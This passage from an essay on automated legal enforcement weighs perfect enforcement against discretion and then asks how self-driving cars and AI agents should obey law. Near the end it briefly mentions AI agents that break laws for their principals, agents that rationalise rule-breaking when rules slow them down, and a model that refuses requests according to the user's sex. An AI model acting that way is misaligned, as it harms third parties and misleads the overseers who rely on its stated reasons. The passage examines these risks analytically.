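None of these methods guarantees leniency, and the later evidence is more mixed on harshness than on disagreement. The clearest case of harshness comes from the vague part of the bankruptcy passage. Most American courts ask whether a debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying a student loan. Many of the law students in Escher and colleagues' study replaced this standard with the federal poverty line because a program can easily compare an income with a number. But judges have cancelled the loans of people who were not living in poverty. Five of the six mixed teams made the test stricter in this or a similar way, while the sixth told users to consult a lawyer.

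The programmers working without lawyers were less consistent. One dropped the hardship exception, so the tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Six of the nine teams left the phrase as it was and asked users to decide whether it applied to them. Some tools were too lenient because their makers mistakenly believed that a student loan could erase a fraud debt.

An omission can make a program harsher or more lenient, depending on what is missing. The Korean transitional provision let some companies keep their status until March 2018 even though they exceeded the new limits, so a program without it would wrongly exclude them. A program that omitted the $250,000 cap in the American tax rule would be too generous. The Italian readings are neither harsh nor lenient, since a reading that hurts one candidate helps another.

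Disagreement among coders is therefore more widespread than harsh enforcement by their programs. Coders disagree when a law leaves out a step that a program needs and nobody with authority has supplied it, and legal training alone does not prevent this. Programs become harsher than existing practice when coders leave out an exception or customary tolerance that softens the rule, or replace a flexible standard with a strict threshold.

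## Whether machines should follow the rule as written or as practised

A program that is stricter than existing practice is worse only if the practice is worth keeping. In their 2015 article, Hartzog and colleagues argued that much of it is. They cautioned "strongly against a goal of perfect enforcement", and saw problems even in cars that won't start for a drunk driver, although drunk driving kills people and a sensor can measure intoxication.

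### The case against perfect enforcement

The argument has four premises:

- Legislators drafted existing laws on the expectation that enforcement would be costly and therefore partial.
- The designers of a program have to settle every exception in advance.
- Some violations are justified.
- A society needs some room for people to disobey.

The problem of exceptions long predates computers. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's *Statesman*, where a speaker argues that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone at once, because people differ and human affairs keep changing. They also cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who broke laws they considered unjust. They argue that if machines made every offence impossible, people would no longer be law-abiding, because they would not be choosing to obey.

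The authors derive their conservation principle from these premises. When an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep or add inefficiency and indeterminacy at another. Inefficiency means the time, money and labour that enforcement takes. Indeterminacy means that the sensor data alone do not determine the outcome, usually because a person still has a choice. If cameras collect the evidence, a person should review what they flag. If a program decides guilt, a person should check the decision, and if penalties go out automatically, a person should hear appeals. Legal limits such as warrants also count as useful inefficiency, as do some countermeasures by the public. The authors think the law should sometimes protect such countermeasures, for example by letting people wear masks to defeat facial recognition.

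One of their examples is Steve Silva, the Modesto officer who rejected about 20 percent of the camera cases he reviewed. But the reasons he gave were mostly about proof. He dismissed a case if he could not identify the driver, if a large vehicle hid the line, or if the car was very close to the line. None of these reasons involves forgiving a driver who clearly ran the light. The example is good evidence that human review catches weak cases, but poorer evidence that it preserves leniency.

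Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that barred automatic traffic surveillance for enforcing traffic laws unless an officer was present, saw the violation and personally issued the ticket. Hartzog and colleagues present this as an example of their principle, but it removes most of the benefit of having a camera. Modesto's very different policy also fits the principle. Hartzog and colleagues want inefficiency in proportion to the automation but give no unit for measuring either, so a city cannot work out whether one officer for 40 cases a day is enough.

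Human reviewers may also get worse at the job. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh (2019) warned of deskilling, the loss of skills and knowledge when automation takes over a task. An officer who has spent years approving photographs may have little practice in making judgements at the roadside.

### Objections and replies

If legislators set a penalty expecting partial enforcement, they can change the penalty. Suppose police catch one speeding driver in a thousand and the fine is $200. Each violation then costs the driver 20 cents on average, but would cost $200 if a machine caught everyone. A legislature could cut the fine to 20 cents, keeping enforcement complete and the average burden unchanged. Legislators' expectation of partial enforcement is thus at least as good a reason to lower penalties as to keep enforcement inefficient.

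If almost nobody obeys a speed limit, the honest course is to raise it publicly, so that voters can see the change, rather than rely on officers to ignore violations. Full enforcement might push legislators to make such changes. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, predicted in a blog post that if police fully enforced every speed limit, people would have to drive very differently, legislators would have to change the laws, or many people would come to resent the system as oppressive. It thought a mixture of the three was most likely.

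Legislatures are slow to change rules, and under literal enforcement drivers would pay the old fines in the meantime. A stronger objection is that the gap between text and practice is sometimes deliberate. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, quoted in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), observed that officials adopt some rules that neither drafters nor enforcers expect anyone to apply in full, because simple rules are easier to write and administer. A 55 mph limit with an unofficial margin is much shorter than a statute that covers hills, overtaking and faulty speedometers. The Oxford Uehiro Centre asks whether legislators who create strict liability offences may even hope that some violations will escape notice.

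Leniency can also have victims. Morse (2019), in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, points out that weak enforcement shifts the burden of lawbreaking onto other people, who pay higher taxes because of tax evasion or breathe air that illegal polluters have contaminated. Speeding can do this too, since the driver saves time while pedestrians bear part of the risk. Whether a tolerance is humane or unfair to third parties depends on the offence.

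The most serious objection concerns who benefits from discretion. *Discretionless Policing* (Joh 2007) cites evidence that American police stop Black and Latino drivers out of proportion to their share of the population, mainly because of race, although research suggests that minority drivers do not break traffic laws significantly more than white drivers. Traffic codes are so detailed that an officer can find a lawful reason to stop almost anyone, and then use the stop to look for drugs or guns. Courts and political pressure had done little to prevent this, so Joh asked whether equipment in cars and roads could report speeds and issue tickets automatically. A camera applies the same threshold to every driver, so a ticket does not depend on an officer's sympathy.

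Joh admits that drivers would lose the chance to plead their case to a "sympathetic ear", and that automation would help only if the police also made fewer traffic stops. Otherwise drivers would face both the cameras and the discriminatory stops. Hartzog and colleagues concede much of the argument. They quote Joh on the harm of stereotyping and advise anyone applying their principle to remember that removing discretion has advantages in some areas.

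They could reply that discretion after a camera has recorded an offence differs from discretion over whom to stop. The camera records offences regardless of the driver's race, and a reviewer can only dismiss cases. This reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, because a reviewer like Silva sees drivers' faces, and a prejudiced one could give the benefit of the doubt selectively. A city could reduce that risk further by hiding the face until the reviewer has judged the rest of the evidence, and by publishing the reasons for dismissals.

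Justified violations are a weaker argument against perfect enforcement than they seem. The ACLU post describes a driver who pulled forward into a junction to let an emergency vehicle pass and received a red-light ticket a week later. If the law excuses that driver, the ticket was a mistake that perfect enforcement would have avoided. A system that took the necessity defence into account could enforce the law completely and still let people rush to hospital, but in practice no sensor records the excuse.

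The argument about disobedience applies mainly to machines that prevent offences. A car that cannot enter a road removes the driver's choice to block it in protest, while a camera only records the protest, and people who openly break a law to show that it is unjust often expect punishment. Surveillance can still discourage quieter disobedience, in which people ignore an outdated law without harming anyone and the public gradually loses interest in enforcing it. That seems a good reason to enforce some laws imperfectly, but it has little bearing on ordinary speeding, since few people who drive at 62 in a 55 mph zone are trying to reform the law.

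### When the machine itself must obey

Most of the group's work concerns machines that enforce law against people. But a self-driving car, or an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, can itself act lawfully or unlawfully. *Superintelligence and Law* calls such systems de facto subjects of law and gives the example of an agent doing market research for a start-up. When the agent collects data from websites, it can comply with their terms of service or breach them, whatever its legal status.

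Some objections to perfect enforcement of speed limits do not apply to a self-driving car that always obeys them. The car has no freedom to lose and cannot practise civil disobedience, and it never incurs excessive fines because it never speeds. Its passengers, however, lose the ability to speed, even when they need to reach a hospital.

Exceptions remain a problem. Hartzog and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a small tree branch sticks out into a road with no oncoming traffic. A human driver would cross the centre line to go around it. An automated car that obeys a ban on crossing a double yellow line might stop abruptly, and the driver behind might crash into it. Lin concludes that making a car "slavishly follow the law" could be foolish and dangerous.

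Faulty data cause a different problem. A robotic car may crawl along a freeway because someone forgot to remove a construction-zone sign, even if the car's programmers understood the traffic code perfectly. Adding more legal exceptions would not help unless the car could also detect that there were no workers or cones.

In both examples the danger comes largely from other drivers, who expect the car to behave as they would. So does the risk of a collision for the driver who keeps to 55 on Interstate 270. If every vehicle on that road were automated and obeyed the limit, the risk would mostly disappear. The best rule for a machine may therefore depend on how many human drivers share the road with it.

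### Three answers

One answer is that a machine should obey the text. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, much of the older scholarship imagined engineers hard-coding a small, fixed set of rules, because it assumed that computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. A better argument for following the text is that a company has no authority to decide which laws to bend. Morse notes that a single piece of compliance software makes legal decisions for many people at once. In one of Morse's hypothetical cases, timekeeping software deducts breaks that employees work through, costing each of them $1,000 a year and ten million workers $10 billion. Similarly, one driver who goes 9 mph over the limit changes nothing, but a carmaker that let its whole fleet do so would be rewriting the limit for thousands of roads.

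Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, also favours firm limits. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the document focuses on human control and will guide the company's models from 2027. "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement would stop an agent from inventing a loophole, but it doesn't settle what a traffic law requires when a branch blocks the lane.

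A second answer is that machines should match accepted human practice. Lin comes close to this view, although he wants ethics as well as custom to guide the car. The best argument for following practice is safety, since people can predict a machine that behaves like everyone else. The law also gives some weight to custom. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe research finding that jurors judging negligence care much more about how common a precaution is than about its cost or effectiveness, and that language models share this tendency.

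But common behaviour is not always good, and participants at the workshop doubted that human behaviour was a high enough standard for machines that can outperform people. One proposal would treat an AI system as unreasonable if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for humans and machines doing the same activity. Under that test, the fact that most people speed would not excuse a self-driving car for speeding.

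Scale is another difficulty. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that actions that are harmless when humans take them may be harmful when AI systems do so at superhuman speed or in huge numbers. One person who ignores a website's terms to copy a few pages does little damage, but a million agents doing the same could overwhelm the site. Officials tolerated such conduct from humans because it was small in scale, so we can infer little from this about whether they would tolerate it from machines.

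The third answer is to obey the law as a competent lawyer would read it, including its defences. O'Keefe and colleagues are its main advocates. They want AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they work for, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break it whenever that served their principal and they expected to get away with it. To decide whether an action is lawful, an agent might predict how a court would rule. They compare this to American federal judges who have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. In making its prediction, the agent could not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, because those affect the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal.

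The table applies each answer to four situations.

| Situation | Text | Human practice | Lawyer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A branch blocks the lane beside a double yellow line | Stop | Go around it | Go around it if the code or a defence allows |
| A forgotten sign sets 15 mph on a freeway | Drive at 15 | Keep up with traffic | Depends on whether the sign still has legal force |
| Traffic moves at 65 in a 55 mph zone | Drive at 55 | Drive at about 65 | Drive at 55, unless the designers accept some legal risk |
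| A passenger urgently needs a hospital | Keep to the limit | Speed | Speed if a necessity defence would probably succeed |

The lawyer's reading works best in the branch and hospital cases, where the law may already contain the exception. It does not solve the ordinary speeding case, because police tolerance is a habit of enforcement and not usually a defence. A lawyer asked whether 65 is legal in a 55 mph zone would normally say no. O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly. They think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, and they consider murder and constitutional violations far more important than jaywalking. But they do not say how much legal risk an agent should take, and setting a speed margin requires deciding that.

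For that reason the lawyer's reading is the most defensible general answer, but it needs help from legislators wherever the text and normal practice are far apart. They could raise the limit, or write a separate rule that lets automated vehicles keep pace with traffic up to a stated speed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument, starting from the jurist Roscoe Pound's 1910 statement that lawyers should write law that people can follow in practice. It extends this to AI agents, whose conduct can only conform to law in a suitable form. A written margin for machines would also make the decision public, unlike an unofficial tolerance in a company's software.

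### Whether language models change the argument

In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues assumed that a program's designers had to anticipate every situation. O'Keefe and colleagues consider that assumption outdated. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, search for changes in the law and reason about a case when it arises, and future agents could consult a lawyer when a question is hard. Nobody would have to write a rule about branches beforehand, because a model could consider the empty opposite lane, the traffic behind and the purpose of the yellow line.

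This substantially weakens the premise about fixing exceptions in advance, but designers still make choices before the machine is used. They decide which laws it must follow and how cautious it should be when the law is unclear. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues also ask whether an agent should follow the words of a law (textualism) or its aim (purposivism). The designers no longer list the exceptions, but their choice of method determines them. For example, a textualist car stops at the branch, while a purposivist one goes around it.

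Better legal reasoning also does not supply missing facts. A model with camera images might work out that the construction zone is empty, but one that receives only the sign's signal cannot. Flexible reading is not necessarily reliable either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as happened in the tests on legal documents.

In enforcement, a driver could give a model an explanation before a ticket goes out, which would restore some of what the driver loses when a camera replaces an officer. But this would not satisfy the conservation principle. Hartzog and colleagues value indeterminacy because it brings in a person with empathy, who also has to live under the law. A model whose answers vary would add indeterminacy without adding such a person. It could also bring back the discrimination that Joh hoped to remove. The workshop proceedings give the example of a model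 that has learned that men commit more violent crime and so refuses a man's request that it would grant a woman.

Flexibility also lets an agent make excuses for breaking rules. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly may learn to treat breaking a rule as necessary whenever the rule slows it down, which a program that only compares a speed with a limit cannot do. O'Keefe and colleagues write that people will need some way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. Participants at the workshop discussed recording how agents reach their decisions, so that anyone harmed by a bad decision has a basis for contesting it.
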